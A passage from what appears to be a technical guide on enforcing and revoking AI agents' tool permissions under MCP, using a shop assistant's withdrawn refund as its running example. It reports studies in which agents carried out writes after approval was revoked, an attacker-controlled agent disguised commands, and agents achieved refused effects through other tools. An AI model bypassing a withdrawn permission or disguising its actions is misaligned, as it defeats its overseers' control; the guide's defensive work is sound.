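The server is usually the best place to run the full procedure, because it has the arguments and the records and performs the call itself. But the nightly refund job from the inventory has its own key to the payment system, so running the procedure on the server has no effect on that job.

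That job's refunds do go through the payment system, which is a good reason to check them there too. But the server calls the payment system with the server's own credential, which doesn't identify the worker or the agent. MCP forbids a server to pass the client's token on to another service, since that would let every server in a chain replay credentials meant for somewhere else. To apply the manager's decision, the payment system would need a separate token that identifies both the worker and the agent and is valid only for that system. Without one, the company can still set coarser limits there, such as a daily maximum for each key.

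Gomez's proposed repair also enforces limits closer to the data. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server can apply rules for each table and field to every tool, whichever client calls it. But its built-in tools are general, such as `read_records`, and permission to use that tool covers every table the server exposes. A builder who limits agents by tool name would lose the precision of the original eight tools unless they also set rules for each table.

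The shop should run the procedure in its server, put a cap on each payment key, and use the client's settings for convenience. If it bought the server from another company and couldn't add a check, the next best choice would be a gateway that every call must pass through.

### Narrow tokens or a policy query

In the approach described so far, the server asks for a decision when the call arrives. The authorization server can instead decide beforehand and issue a token for that one action. McGuinness compares the two approaches in detail.

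To get a narrow token, the client requests permission from the authorization server to issue a $40 refund on order 1187. The authorization server evaluates the request, gets approval if necessary, and issues a token that describes exactly that refund. The client sends the token with the call, and the MCP server compares the token's description with the call's arguments. This check requires no lookup, so it works even if the MCP server can't reach the permission records.

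With a policy query, the client keeps its ordinary token and simply makes the call. The server, as the enforcement point, describes the call to a decision service, which answers yes or no. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, set out a standard format for these messages, so a company can replace its decision service without rewriting its servers. For the kettle refund, the query could look like this:

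```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "worker-7" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund", "properties": { "cents": 4000 } },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "1187" },
  "context":  { "agent": "support-assistant", "task": "ticket-42" }
}
```

At 12:01:05 the answer is `{"decision": false}`.

The main difficulty with narrow tokens is that the authorization server needs detailed information about the action. A general sign-in service has data on users and scopes, but not on whether order 1187 belongs to ticket 42 or cost $40. The company can build an authorization server specially for the shop, wait for an industry vocabulary that covers refunds, or have the authorization server consult the shop's own system before it issues the token. McGuinness points out that with the last option, the decision is still made at the resource, only earlier. The client also needs a new token for every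 new action, which adds a round trip each time.

Narrow tokens can still go stale. In McGuinness's example, an agent gets permission to read a company's financial figures, but the user loses access to the finance system before the agent reads them. The server would hand over the figures if it checked only the token, but would refuse if it queried the policy just before reading them. A stale narrow token still does much less damage than a stale broad one. In the shop, it could allow one $40 refund, or several if the server doesn't count uses, while the original token covers refunds on any order until 13:00:00.

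Other parties can't verify the decision from a policy query, so if the work passes through several companies, each has to run its own query against its own records. A token can be sent with the request to prove that the authorization server approved the action. McGuinness therefore recommends tokens when authority has to be sent with the request or the receiver can't reach a policy service, and queries when the action has serious consequences or only the server can interpret it.

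The shop controls both the server and the records, so it should use a query. It could also add narrow tokens for extra protection. The token would then supply a small K, and the query would supply the other three sets. An experimental proposal called Transaction Challenge combines tokens and queries differently. The server describes the exact transaction, and the client takes that description to the authorization server to get a matching token. The client doesn't have to work out what to request, but this is one person's proposal and few products are likely to support it.

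### A handle is a name

The shop might have one tool that prepares a refund and returns a handle, `rf_8c1e`, and another that later takes the handle from the client and issues the refund. MCP treats a handle as a name and not a capability, so `rf_8c1e` identifies the refund but doesn't authorize anyone to issue it.

If the server treated the handle as proof of permission, anyone who found it in a log or guessed it could issue the refund. *Security Best Practices* recommends storing each item under both the handle and the user's identity, which the server takes from the verified token. A different user who presents the same handle then finds nothing. Handles should also be random, so an attacker who has seen `rf_8c1e` can't guess the next one. Expiry also helps.

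Checking who owns the handle isn't enough, however. Suppose the assistant prepared the refund at 12:00:30, while refunds were still allowed, and tries to issue it at 12:01:05. The handle belongs to the right user, but the grant is gone. The server has to look up what the handle refers to and put that effect through the full procedure. Storing the agent with the handle is also a good idea, since one worker may run two assistants with different grants.

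A server without authentication can't follow the rule, because it has no verified user to compare with the handle. Anyone who has the handle can use it, which makes it a bearer token in practice. Under Model Context Protocol, such handles should be hard to guess and have a limited lifetime. These protections may be enough for a shopping basket, but they aren't enough for refunds.

### Servers on the user's own machine

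Under MCP, local servers that use standard input and output take their credentials from the environment, as they already did in Model Context Protocol (2025). Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that the client starts such a server as a subprocess, and that neither has to authenticate to the other. No token arrives with the call, so the first two checks in the procedure have nothing to check.

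Using standard input and output at least limits access to the client that started the server. If a local server uses HTTP, other programs on the machine may be able to reach it, and sometimes a malicious web page can too. *Security Best Practices* recommends that local HTTP servers require a token or use a restricted channel that the operating system protects.

The server still has to identify the user and the agent. It can read both from a credential that the company issues for one worker and one assistant, then query the current grants on every call, as a remote server would. But the worker, or a coding assistant that can run commands, may be able to change the server's code or read its credentials. A check in a local server therefore limits an agent that uses the server as intended, but offers little protection against a person or agent trying to bypass it.

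This matters less if the local server can't do much on its own. The shop should keep the payment key off the laptop and have the local server forward refund requests to a company server, using a short-lived credential for that worker and assistant. The company server then runs the full procedure. When a tool acts on the laptop itself, such as one that deletes files, no remote server is involved, so the operating system has to enforce the permissions, with a sandbox that gives the local server access to only the folders it needs.

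### One policy based on relationships and one based on attributes

The `read_current_grants_and_policy` step needs rules to read. OpenFGA stores permissions as relationships between people, groups, roles and tools. A small model for the shop, adapted from the pattern in OpenFGA's guide for MCP servers, could be:

```
type user
type agent
type group
  relations
    define member: [user]
type role
  relations
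    define assignee: [user, group#member]
type tool
  relations
    define can_call: [user, agent, role#assignee]
```

The model says which relationships are possible, and separate records say which ones exist:

```
user:worker-7           member     group:support
group:support#member    assignee   role:refunds
role:refunds#assignee   can_call   tool:refund
agent:assistant         can_call   tool:refund
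```

The server makes two queries for the kettle refund. The first checks whether `user:worker-7` can call the refund tool, and OpenFGA finds a path through the support group and the refunds role. The second checks whether `agent:assistant` can call it. The manager's action at 12:01:00 deleted the last record, so the second answer is no and the server refuses the call. The worker keeps their own permission. OpenFGA recommends giving an agent its own entry so that a company can limit or revoke the agent's access independently.

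OpenFGA can also make a grant temporary. The server sends the current time with the query, and OpenFGA returns yes only within the permitted period. The time should come from the server's clock, because a client that could set the time could revive an expired grant. The model above doesn't limit amounts or orders, so the shop would have to add those limits with more relationships and conditions, or check them in the server's code.

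An attribute-based rule looks at properties of the call instead of a chain of relationships. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a rule that blocks every tool that can change something. Without its JSON wrapping, it amounts to:

```
deny:  everyone
from:  mcp.googleapis.com/tools.call
when:  api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The first `false` in the condition is a default. If a tool has no label saying whether it is read-only, the rule treats it as able to make changes and refuses the call. A missing fact should lead to a refusal, and here it keeps a new tool blocked until someone labels it.

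An administrator can apply the rule to a whole organization, so it covers agents that nobody has added to the permission records yet. A second attribute identifies the client program, so a rule can target one agent. Google supports both attributes only in rules that deny access, so they can only shrink P. In the shop, the rule would be too broad, because it would stop the assistant from editing tickets as well as issuing refunds.

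The rule works only if the labels are accurate. Under MCP, clients should not trust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless they trust the server, so a company that copies Google's approach should have its own staff set the labels.

Most companies will probably want both kinds of rule. They can use relationships for the permissions of particular people and agents, which change often, and deny rules for limits that should hold regardless of individual grants.

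### What a check costs

Evaluating the rules takes almost no time. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) measured the Agent Governance Toolkit on a single Windows computer:

| What the toolkit did for each action | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.0086 ms | 0.0321 ms |
| Policy, trust score, privilege level and tamper-evident log | 0.069 ms | 0.416 ms |

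Writing the log took 68% of the median time in the second row. The number of rules made little practical difference, since a policy check with 100 rules took a median of 0.0193 ms. Microsoft compares the full 0.069 ms with a language-model call of 200 to 2,000 ms and puts the overhead below 0.04%. At the 99th percentile, the overhead would still be negligible, at about 0.2% of the fastest model call.

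These figures don't include the time needed to read the current grants, because the benchmark ran in one process with no network or disk access and used rules already in memory. According to Microsoft's page on limitations, a network round trip in a distributed system takes 1 to 10 ms. Adding 10 ms lengthens a 200 ms model call by 5% and a 2,000 ms one by 0.5%. A support worker waiting for a refund wouldn't notice the delay, but a service that handles thousands of calls a second might need more database capacity.

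### When the policy service is down

If the policy service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a server that must check with it before every refund can't issue any for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The server could instead let calls through when it gets no answer, which engineers call failing open.

Google faced this choice after a large outage. On 12 June 2025, according to its report as quoted by Willison (2025), a policy change with unintended blank fields spread to all of Google Cloud's regions within seconds. Service Control, which checks requests against policies and quotas, couldn't handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly around the world. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies affected. In the copy of the report published by Ventrata, a customer, Google promised to make Service Control fail open,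 so that a failed check would no longer stop requests.

That is reasonable for a quota, where a mistake lets someone use a little too much of a service for a while. It would be a bad choice for refunds, because money sent out wrongly may not come back, and an attacker who could overload the policy service could then issue refunds. The shop's server should refuse refunds during an outage, while workers issue urgent ones by hand. It could let the assistant keep reading tickets based on a recent cached answer, as long as the company adds that grace period to the revocation window for reading.

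The outage also shows the danger of releasing every policy change to all regions at once. Releasing changes one region at a time would have contained the damage, but it would also delay withdrawing grants. The shop can test rule changes and then release them in stages. Withdrawing a grant only deletes a record in a format the system already handles, so it should take effect everywhere immediately.

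Microsoft's toolkit refuses a call if an error occurs while it evaluates the policy, but by default it allows every call if no policy is loaded. A developer who forgot to load the policy files would see no outage, and the dashboard would show "governed" even though no rule applied. Microsoft recommends a strict mode in which every action needs an explicit rule allowing it, so a missing policy file stops the assistant's work.

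## Closing the gap between the check and the action

The shop's server reads the current grants at 12:00:59.9 and finds that the assistant may refund the $40. The manager withdraws the assistant's permission to make refunds at 12:01:00.0, and the payment goes out at 12:01:00.1. The server read the right record and followed the right procedure, but its answer was out of date by the time of the payment.

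A withdrawal of permission rarely happens to fall in such a short gap between the check and the action. Suppose a company pays 10,000 refunds a day, each with a 0.2-second gap. At any moment, an average of 0.02 refunds have passed the check but not been paid, so about one withdrawal in 43 would come too late to stop a refund. If each refund waits a minute in a queue after the check, the average rises to about seven. An attacker who can delay calls after the check could also hold one back until its permission is gone.

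Programmers often guard against such changes with a version check. The server records that ticket 42 is at version 7 and tells the next system to act only if the ticket is still at version 7. HTTP has a standard header for this, `If-Match`. But the manager changed the permission records, not the ticket, so the version check still passes.

Santos-Grueiro showed this with coding agents that fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. When the release service checked only the code repository's state, agents running three models from OpenAI and Anthropic made all 12 of their production releases even though the owner had already silently revoked approval. The code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the approval, in the same operation that published the code, none of the revoked releases went through.

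### A complete justification at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro's rule, called commit-time authorization, requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect at the commit point. A justification has five parts:

| Part | In the kettle refund | What could invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| g, a live grant | The manager's approval of one $40 refund on order 1187 | The manager withdraws it |
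| p, current premises | Ticket 42 is still at the version that the manager read | The customer writes that the kettle works after all |
| d, completed dependencies | The warehouse has confirmed the return | The confirmation hasn't arrived |
| b, a binding to the exact effect | The payment request is for $40 on order 1187, to the original card | Someone changes the order number |
| e, a permitted path | The assistant's task on ticket 42 is still open | The worker cancels the task |

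For an exact effect c, a justification J = (g, p, d, b, e) and a commit time t, the condition is

Valid(J, c, t) = Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c, t) ∧ Current(p, t) ∧ Ready(d, t) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e, t).

Complete means that J has every part the policy requires. A policy must always require a grant and a binding, but it can omit the other three parts if they don't apply. Trusted means that each fact comes from a service authorized to provide it, such as the ticket system for the ticket's version. Coherent means that all the facts belong to the same justification. The system may apply c at time t if Valid(J, c, t) holds for at least one J.

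The four sets in the earlier formula for A(t) cover the grant and the general policy. This condition adds the facts the approver relied on, and it sets t to the moment of payment instead of the lookup. It also allows for a second approval, so if two managers have each approved the refund and one withdraws, the other's approval is enough.

The binding matters even when nothing changes, because in 12 of the 17 advisories described earlier, the product executed something the approval had never covered. An approved call can also have a different effect by the time it runs, even with the same arguments, for example because an alias now expands differently. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent". If a worker approves an email to a mailing list and someone then joins the list, the message reaches an extra person. The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, starts with a dry run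 to find out what the call would do.

### Separate facts that don't add up to a permission

The Coherent condition prevents a less obvious mistake, which Santos-Grueiro calls evidence pooling. Suppose version 7 of ticket 42 says that the kettle arrived broken. A manager gives approval 3 for a $40 refund. The customer then adds that only the lid is cracked, which creates version 8. A second manager reads this and gives approval 4 for the same refund, then revokes it after deciding to send a new lid. Nobody remembers to withdraw approval 3.

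| Justification | Is the grant live? | Does it rest on the current ticket, version 8? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it rests on version 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes | No |
| Grant from approval 3, ticket version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | No, the parts belong to different approvals |

A server that checks each item separately would pay the refund, because it would find a live grant for $40 on order 1187 and an approval record that names the current version of the ticket. Both are authentic and up to date, but no manager who has read version 8 still wants the customer to get $40.

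The rule requires a single justification that supplies every part, but the server has checked only that each part is supplied by some justification, which could be a different one for each part. To enforce the rule, Santos-Grueiro has each service sign its facts together with the identifier of the justification they belong to. This works only if no two justifications share an identifier and each justification names the ticket version that was current when its grant was given.

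When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier check from a working system, the system applied a pooled change that it had rejected with the check in place. These were constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories involves pooling. The shop can avoid the problem with little effort by storing the ticket version in the grant record, so that one lookup returns both the grant and the version.

### When one service owns everything

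If the grants, tickets and refunds are all in one database, the server can close the gap completely by checking and acting in a single transaction:

```
begin transaction
    grant  = read and lock the grant for this refund
    ticket = read and lock ticket 42
    if grant is live
       and grant.effect == requested effect
       and grant.ticket_version == ticket.version:
           record the refund
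           mark the grant as used
           commit
    else:
           roll back and refuse
```

Withdrawing the grant changes the same row that the transaction locks. If the refund gets the lock first, the withdrawal waits a few milliseconds and takes effect afterwards. If the withdrawal gets it first, the refund finds no live grant. Either way, no money goes out after the withdrawal takes effect. Santos-Grueiro tested this by trying to withdraw an approval between the check and the write. The withdrawal had to wait when the lock was in place, but without the lock it succeeded and the write still went through.

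The lock is useless if the withdrawal is recorded somewhere else, such as in a separate permission service. The server also shouldn't hold the lock while it waits for a person's decision on approval or for an outside company to process a payment, because the manager couldn't withdraw the grant during that time.

An earlier check is still useful for refusing bad calls quickly and explaining why. COMMITGATE, the program Santos-Grueiro built to apply the rule, looks for a complete justification before the call reaches the service that makes the change. That result is provisional, so the service checks again in its own transaction. It should search all the available justifications, because if it rechecks only the one COMMITGATE chose, it may refuse a refund that another manager's approval still covers. A service that makes all the checks itself is just as safe without COMMITGATE.

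### When two services are involved

The shop keeps its own grants but pays through a separate payment service, and a transaction in one can't lock a row in the other. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact effect:

1. The permission service checks the justification and issues a reservation for a $40 refund on order 1187. The reservation names the grant, the policy version, the ticket version, an expiry time and a random identifier.
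2. The server sends the reservation to the payment service with the refund request.
3. The payment service checks that the reservation is genuine and unexpired, and that it matches the request and the current ticket version.
4. In one transaction, it pays the refund and records the identifier as used. Anyone who presents the same reservation again gets a refusal.

In the opening example, the permission service could issue a reservation at 12:00:59.9 and the payment service would still accept it at 12:01:00.1. The reservation limits the gap but doesn't remove it.

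To find the limit, let τ be the reservation's lifetime and ε the furthest that either service's clock can be from the true time. The permission service issues the reservation at true time T₀, when its own clock reads T₀ + a, and stamps it with the expiry time T₀ + a + τ. At true time T, the payment service's clock reads T + b. It accepts the reservation only if

T + b ≤ T₀ + a + τ, so T − T₀ ≤ τ + a − b.

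Since a is at most ε and b is at least −ε, the longest possible delay is

T − T₀ ≤ τ + 2ε.

The worst case is when the first clock runs fast and the second runs slow. With τ = 2 s and ε = 50 ms, the limit is 2 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.1 seconds. A reservation issued at 12:00:59.9 could still be used until 12:01:02.0, two seconds after the permission was withdrawn. If the permission service always reads the current grants before issuing a reservation, the revocation window is also 2.1 seconds.

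A shorter lifetime narrows the window but makes more legitimate calls fail. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with 16 simultaneous requests for different targets, at least 95% succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all succeeded with 300 milliseconds. Those services ran on machines in one data-centre zone. An earlier setup ran all 16 workers in one client process and completed almost no requests within 100 milliseconds, because the client was slow to pass the reservations on. The shop could start with two seconds, measure how long its refunds take, and then shorten the lifetime.

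Lifetimes don't help when several requests try to change the same ticket. The first change creates a new ticket version, so the other 15 reservations no longer match it, and those requests have to start again with a new check.

The payment service also doesn't recheck whether the worker has cancelled the task, so a reservation that the permission service issued before the cancellation still works until it expires. Ending it immediately would require a way to revoke reservations or a transaction spanning both services. According to Santos-Grueiro, a rival system called CONTINUITY does recheck the original permission during this period, but it accepts a permission given for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket has moved to version 8. For refunds, the shop needs to decide whether a two-second delay in withdrawing permission is worse than a payment based on an out-of-date complaint.

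### Permission records in many places

A company that copies its permission records between data centres must also keep changes in the right order. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's permission system, which copies more than two trillion access lists to tens of data centres. Google wanted to protect its services from what the paper calls the "new enemy" problem.

For example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add some new text. Bob opens the document through a data centre that hasn't yet received the removal, so the server there applies the old access list and shows him the new text. This is harmful because Charlie added the text after Bob lost access. If the document hadn't changed, a short delay would have done little harm, since Bob had already been allowed to read the old text.

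Always checking the newest records would prevent this, but it would require slow communication between distant data centres. Zanzibar instead issues a token, called a zookie, that contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit, and Zanzibar answers from its latest records and returns a zookie. The service stores the zookie with the text and sends it along whenever someone wants to read that version. Zanzibar then uses access lists at least as recent as the zookie, so that

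time of the access lists used ≥ time in the zookie > time of Bob's removal.

For this to work, the timestamps must follow the real order of events, even if Alice told Charlie about the new text by phone. Google's Spanner database guarantees this order. Zanzibar can still answer most checks from a nearby copy, and Pang and colleagues report that more than 95% of them took less than 10 milliseconds.

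In the shop, a zookie would stop the assistant from reading a message added to ticket 42 after the manager had removed the assistant's access to tickets. It wouldn't stop the kettle refund, because the ticket last changed before 12:01:00 and access lists from before the withdrawal are recent enough for the ticket's zookie. The refund needs a check against the latest records, which is how Zanzibar handles edits.

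Even that doesn't close the gap between the check and the action, because Zanzibar doesn't require the check on Charlie's edit to be in the same transaction as the edit. Alice could remove Charlie after the check, and the text would still be saved. A company with replicated records therefore needs to run the check against the latest records and then use a transaction or a reservation to connect the check to the payment.

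### What happened when the check moved to the commit

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause before a tool call so that a person can approve it. After approval, it runs the call without rereading the approval or the data behind it. Santos-Grueiro left LangChain unchanged and added an adapter that checks for a complete justification before the tool runs, and a ticket service that checks again in its own write transaction.

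Five models worked through cases in which the ticket or its approval changed before an approved write ran. Without the adapter, 23 of 25 runs reached the change. LangChain's ordinary path then applied all 28 pending writes, although none was still authorized. In the matching runs with the adapter, the adapter refused all 28. The models had no turn between the change and the write, so a more careful model couldn't have prevented the unauthorized writes.

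The protected system got this result while still allowing approved writes. In the main LangChain study, the models attempted 131 writes. All 62 with a current and exact approval succeeded, and the system refused the other 69. Some of these refusals look too strict. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the model hadn't read cancelled the approval. This caused 16 refusals. In another case, a person approved two changes to a ticket together, and the first change cancelled the approval for the second.

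A builder can avoid many of these refusals by making each approval depend only on the facts that matter to it. In a separate test, nine harmless changes all blocked legitimate work when the services used one version counter for everything, but none did when the approvals listed only the relevant facts. For the kettle refund, the shop could track the order, the amount and the customer's complaint, and ignore changes to the ticket's colour label.

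Santos-Grueiro also compared several defences in a setup with separate approval and ticket services. Each combination of defence and case ran 15 times, with the same outcome every time:

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
| Ticket version only (`If-Match`) | Applied | Applied |
| Client checks both services again | Refused | Applied |
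| Second check just before the write, outside its transaction | Refused | Applied |
| COMMITGATE with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

All five allowed the change when the approval was still valid or when a second approval covered it. Extra checks outside the transaction stopped the easy case but not the one at the start of this section. In the last row, though, every withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. A withdrawal after that would have allowed an unauthorized change until the reservation expired. Santos-Grueiro confirmed this in a separate test with simulated clocks.

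These results show that the software applied the policy it was given, but not whether the policy included every fact that mattered or how often approvals change at such moments in real companies.

#### Cost

When requests arrived one at a time, COMMITGATE's median time for an initial check was 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program enforcing the same policy. The whole process took 47 to 57 milliseconds, on average less than a millisecond longer than with the simpler program. Most of that time went on network requests and on saving records to disk in two services, which the simpler program also had to do. A builder who currently makes a single lookup should therefore expect reservations to add tens of milliseconds.

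#### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro also proved the main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the model, the service never accepts a mixture of parts from different justifications. Every change has a valid justification when the service commits it, and each reservation works once, for one exact effect, within τ + 2ε.

The proofs assume that every change goes through the protected service, that the check and the change are one indivisible step, that the clocks stay within their limits, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. The result about ticket versions also requires honest issuers and unique identifiers, and Santos-Grueiro's own two-service prototypes don't fully meet the first of these.

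Counterexamples in Lean show why some of the assumptions are needed. For instance, a program that bypasses the protected service, such as the shop's nightly refund job, can make an unauthorized change even if that service works perfectly. The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python code that ran in the tests, and they leave out crashes and policy changes.

### Other ways to bind an approval to what runs

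*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists several systems from the same year that, like Santos-Grueiro's work, use commit-time checks. Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes* (2026) is a useful comparison because it starts from a different weakness, which is that many coding agents write the summaries their users approve. An agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmless settings change while it runs a command that downloads and executes code.

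Weng puts a separate program between the agent and the computer. The program works out what the real command does, shows that to the user, and stores a hash of the exact action with the approval. If the agent submits a different action under that approval, the hash doesn't match and the program rejects it. In a small test of this feature, the program rejected all three substituted actions.

For the kettle refund, Weng's method would reveal that a call described as "$40 on order 1187" was really for $400, and would stop anyone from changing the call after the worker clicked "approve". But the method doesn't check whether the grant is still live. The refund at 12:01:00.1 is the same action that the worker approved, so its hash still matches. Santos-Grueiro's rule has the opposite weakness. It enforces whatever the approver recorded but doesn't ensure that the approver understood it, so a system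 that relies on human approval needs both the method and the rule.

Weng's prototype is also incomplete. It assumes that the agent can't bypass the checking program, which a real product would have to guarantee with a sandbox. Working out what a command does is difficult. The prototype let through 10% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary programs without a warning, and it couldn't classify 87% of 28,798 examples of normal commands. A tool with a few fixed arguments, such as a refund, should be much easier to describe accurately than a shell command.

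Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured what each kind of binding contributes. A program made changes between approval and execution, which left 4,403 actions invalid and 5,899 still valid. Every method kept all the valid actions, but they differed on the invalid ones:

| What the system checked at execution | Invalid actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing after the approval | 100% |
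| That the action was the same | 60.5% |
| That the permissions and related facts still held | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

The exact percentages depend on the mix of changes that Shu's program generated, but the experiment shows that neither check can replace the other. Shu's full method did worse on 2,560 attacks from the test suite for CONTINUITY, where it carried out 25% of the invalid actions and CONTINUITY carried out none. Many of those attacks relied on facts that Shu's method didn't record, such as where data had come from.

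A reimplementation labelled "CommitGuard-faithful" carried out 44.5% in the same suite. Santos-Grueiro links that figure to commit-time authorization, but objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different service to apply the changes. The objection is reasonable, but it also shows how much the method depends on someone choosing the right list of facts.

### Email and other effects that can't be undone

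The methods so far work best when the service that makes the change can also check the permission. An outside email provider or payment company won't check the shop's grants or accept its reservations, so the shop's own service must use up the reservation before passing the request on. After the handover, the shop can no longer be sure of stopping the effect, so the handover becomes the commit point.

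*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) distinguishes providers that can apply a change in the same transaction as its authorization from those that can't. If the provider can, a withdrawal of authority stops the change only if it comes first. If the provider can't, the system makes its final check and saves a record of the attempt before sending the request. A withdrawal after that stops future requests but not this one.

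A lost reply makes the problem worse. Suppose the shop asks its provider to email the customer about the refund, and the connection fails before an answer arrives. The customer may get two emails if the shop tries again, or none if it assumes the first attempt worked. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) argues that no protocol can resolve this safely unless the provider helps, for example by reporting what happened to the first request.

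Many providers support idempotency keys. The shop attaches a unique key to a request, and if it sends the same request again with the same key, the provider returns the original result instead of repeating the action. When money is involved, this matters as much as the permission check, because without it, resending the request can turn one approved $40 refund into two.

The key doesn't help if the shop gives up on the first request and creates a new one with a new key, since both may go through. AID-Guard therefore counts the approval as used while the outcome is unknown. It allows a replacement only after the provider has confirmed that the first request has had no effect and never will.

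Tong and colleagues tested this in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to complete it and processed one replacement. Ten trials with scheduled emails at the provider Resend also produced no duplicates, but these worked because the emails hadn't gone out yet. The protection at Resend lasts only 24 hours because that is how long it stores its keys.

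AID-Guard's prototype raised the median time for a call from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, though Tong and colleagues say they haven't optimized it. A support worker might accept four extra seconds for a large refund, but probably not for every ticket edit.

A program can sometimes reverse an effect, for example by deleting a draft. But *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a reversal is a separate operation, with its own permissions and its own ways to fail, and that deleting a record doesn't retract a message someone has already received. If the manager has just withdrawn the assistant's permission to send email, the assistant can't send a correction, so a person has to send it.

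Holding the message back until the last moment is safer. *Cordon* (2026) puts outside actions in an outbox, a list of requests waiting to be sent. It then checks the whole task and its permissions, releasing the requests if the check passes and canceling them if it fails. *Atomix* (2026) similarly delays irreversible effects until the work they depend on has finished.

However, an action can wait for earlier work and still be unauthorized. When Santos-Grueiro ran Atomix with checks on the data but not on the approval, six of its ten publications were unauthorized. With approval checks in the same write transaction, only the four authorized publications went ahead.

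The shop could keep each email in its outbox for 30 seconds, then check the grant and mark the email as released in one transaction. That gives the manager or the worker time to stop it. The release should also expire after a few seconds. Otherwise, if the sending program crashes just after the check, it could restart an hour later and send the email after the permission has ended.

The refund and the email about it go through different providers, so they can't happen in a single step. The shop should send the email only after the payment company confirms the refund. If the manager withdraws permission after the refund but before the email, the customer gets $40 without an explanation. If the shop sent the email first, it could promise the customer $40 and the server could then reject the refund.

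## Handling permissions withdrawn while a task is running

When the shop's server refuses the kettle refund at 12:01:05, no money leaves the shop, but the assistant is still in the middle of its task and chooses its next step based on the server's reply. If the reply looks like a technical error, the assistant may retry the refund or look for another way to pay the customer. Its client may even ask the support worker for the permission the manager has just removed.

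### Matching the response to the failure

The right response to one kind of failure can be harmful after another.

| What went wrong | What the server returns | What should happen next | When to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token is missing, invalid or expired | 401 | The client gets a new token and retries | After one renewal |
| The token lacks a scope that the current grants would allow | 403 with the label `insufficient_scope` | The client asks for more permission and retries | After a few attempts |
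| The server has no tool by that name | An unknown-tool error | The client refetches the list and the model plans again | If the new list has no suitable tool |
| A passing fault, such as a timeout | A server error, or nothing | The client retries, if a repeat can't duplicate the effect | After a few attempts, with longer waits |
| Someone withdrew the permission | A refusal that gives this reason, without `insufficient_scope` | The agent uses another authorized route, or stops and tells the user | Immediately |

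The Model Context Protocol defines 401 and 403 responses but has no code for a withdrawn permission. A 403 covers missing scopes and insufficient permissions in general, so the builder has to indicate elsewhere in the response that a permission was withdrawn.

A withdrawal can also look like one of the other failures. For example, if the manager ends the assistant's whole session, the next call gets a 401 error. The client should try once to renew the token and treat a refusal from the authorization server as final.

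A call that times out may still have worked, so a retry could repeat its effect. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified only if an idempotency key prevents a second effect or there is proof that the first call never ran. Some models choose the wrong key. When a spare key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time. It is safer for the client to store the key and attach it automatically.

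Each retry also needs a fresh check of the grants, in case someone has withdrawn the permission since the first attempt.

### What to tell the agent

An agent that mistakes a withdrawal for a fault will often keep trying. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that three agent products pass refusals to the model in the same form as tool errors, so only the wording distinguishes them. In tests with nine models, agents responded to an unexplained failure much as they did to a technical fault. A message such as "request failed" is therefore a poor way to refuse an agent's attempt to issue a refund.

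Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to tell an agent why its call was blocked. In *LEANGUARD*, they put a policy checker between five Qwen models and the tools for a set of customer-service tasks. One version told the agent only that its call hadn't run. The other named the rule the call broke and added a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With the explanation, agents repeated blocked calls less often, and the number of actions they later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. Four of the five models finished more tasks, but the largest finished fewer (71.2% instead of 75.9%).

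Developers often write error messages that suggest another tool, which helps when a tool is broken. However, Lian and colleagues found that including this suggestion in a refusal often led agents to achieve the refused effect another way. Removing it from refusals reduced bypasses of high-risk refusals from 63% to 18% across four models. When the host also recorded each refused effect and blocked every route to it, agents bypassed none of these refusals and recovered from real faults almost as often as before (82% instead of 83%).

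These results are compatible because the useful hints named a condition that the agent still had to meet, and the checker tested every later call, whereas the harmful hints pointed to a tool that the policy didn't cover. A refusal should therefore mention an alternative only if the server has confirmed a separate grant for it.

For the kettle, the server could return:

```
{
  "status": "refused",
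  "reason": "permission withdrawn",
  "effect": "$40 refund on order 1187, by any route",
  "retry": false,
  "next": "Tell the worker that no refund was issued."
}
```

MCP doesn't define these fields. The message describes the effect instead of the tool because the shop pays out automatically when a ticket's status changes to "refund agreed". The server should also refuse that status change until the manager records a new grant. The message should leave out confidential reasons, such as a fraud investigation, because the model might repeat them to the customer.

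### When the client asks the worker to overrule the manager

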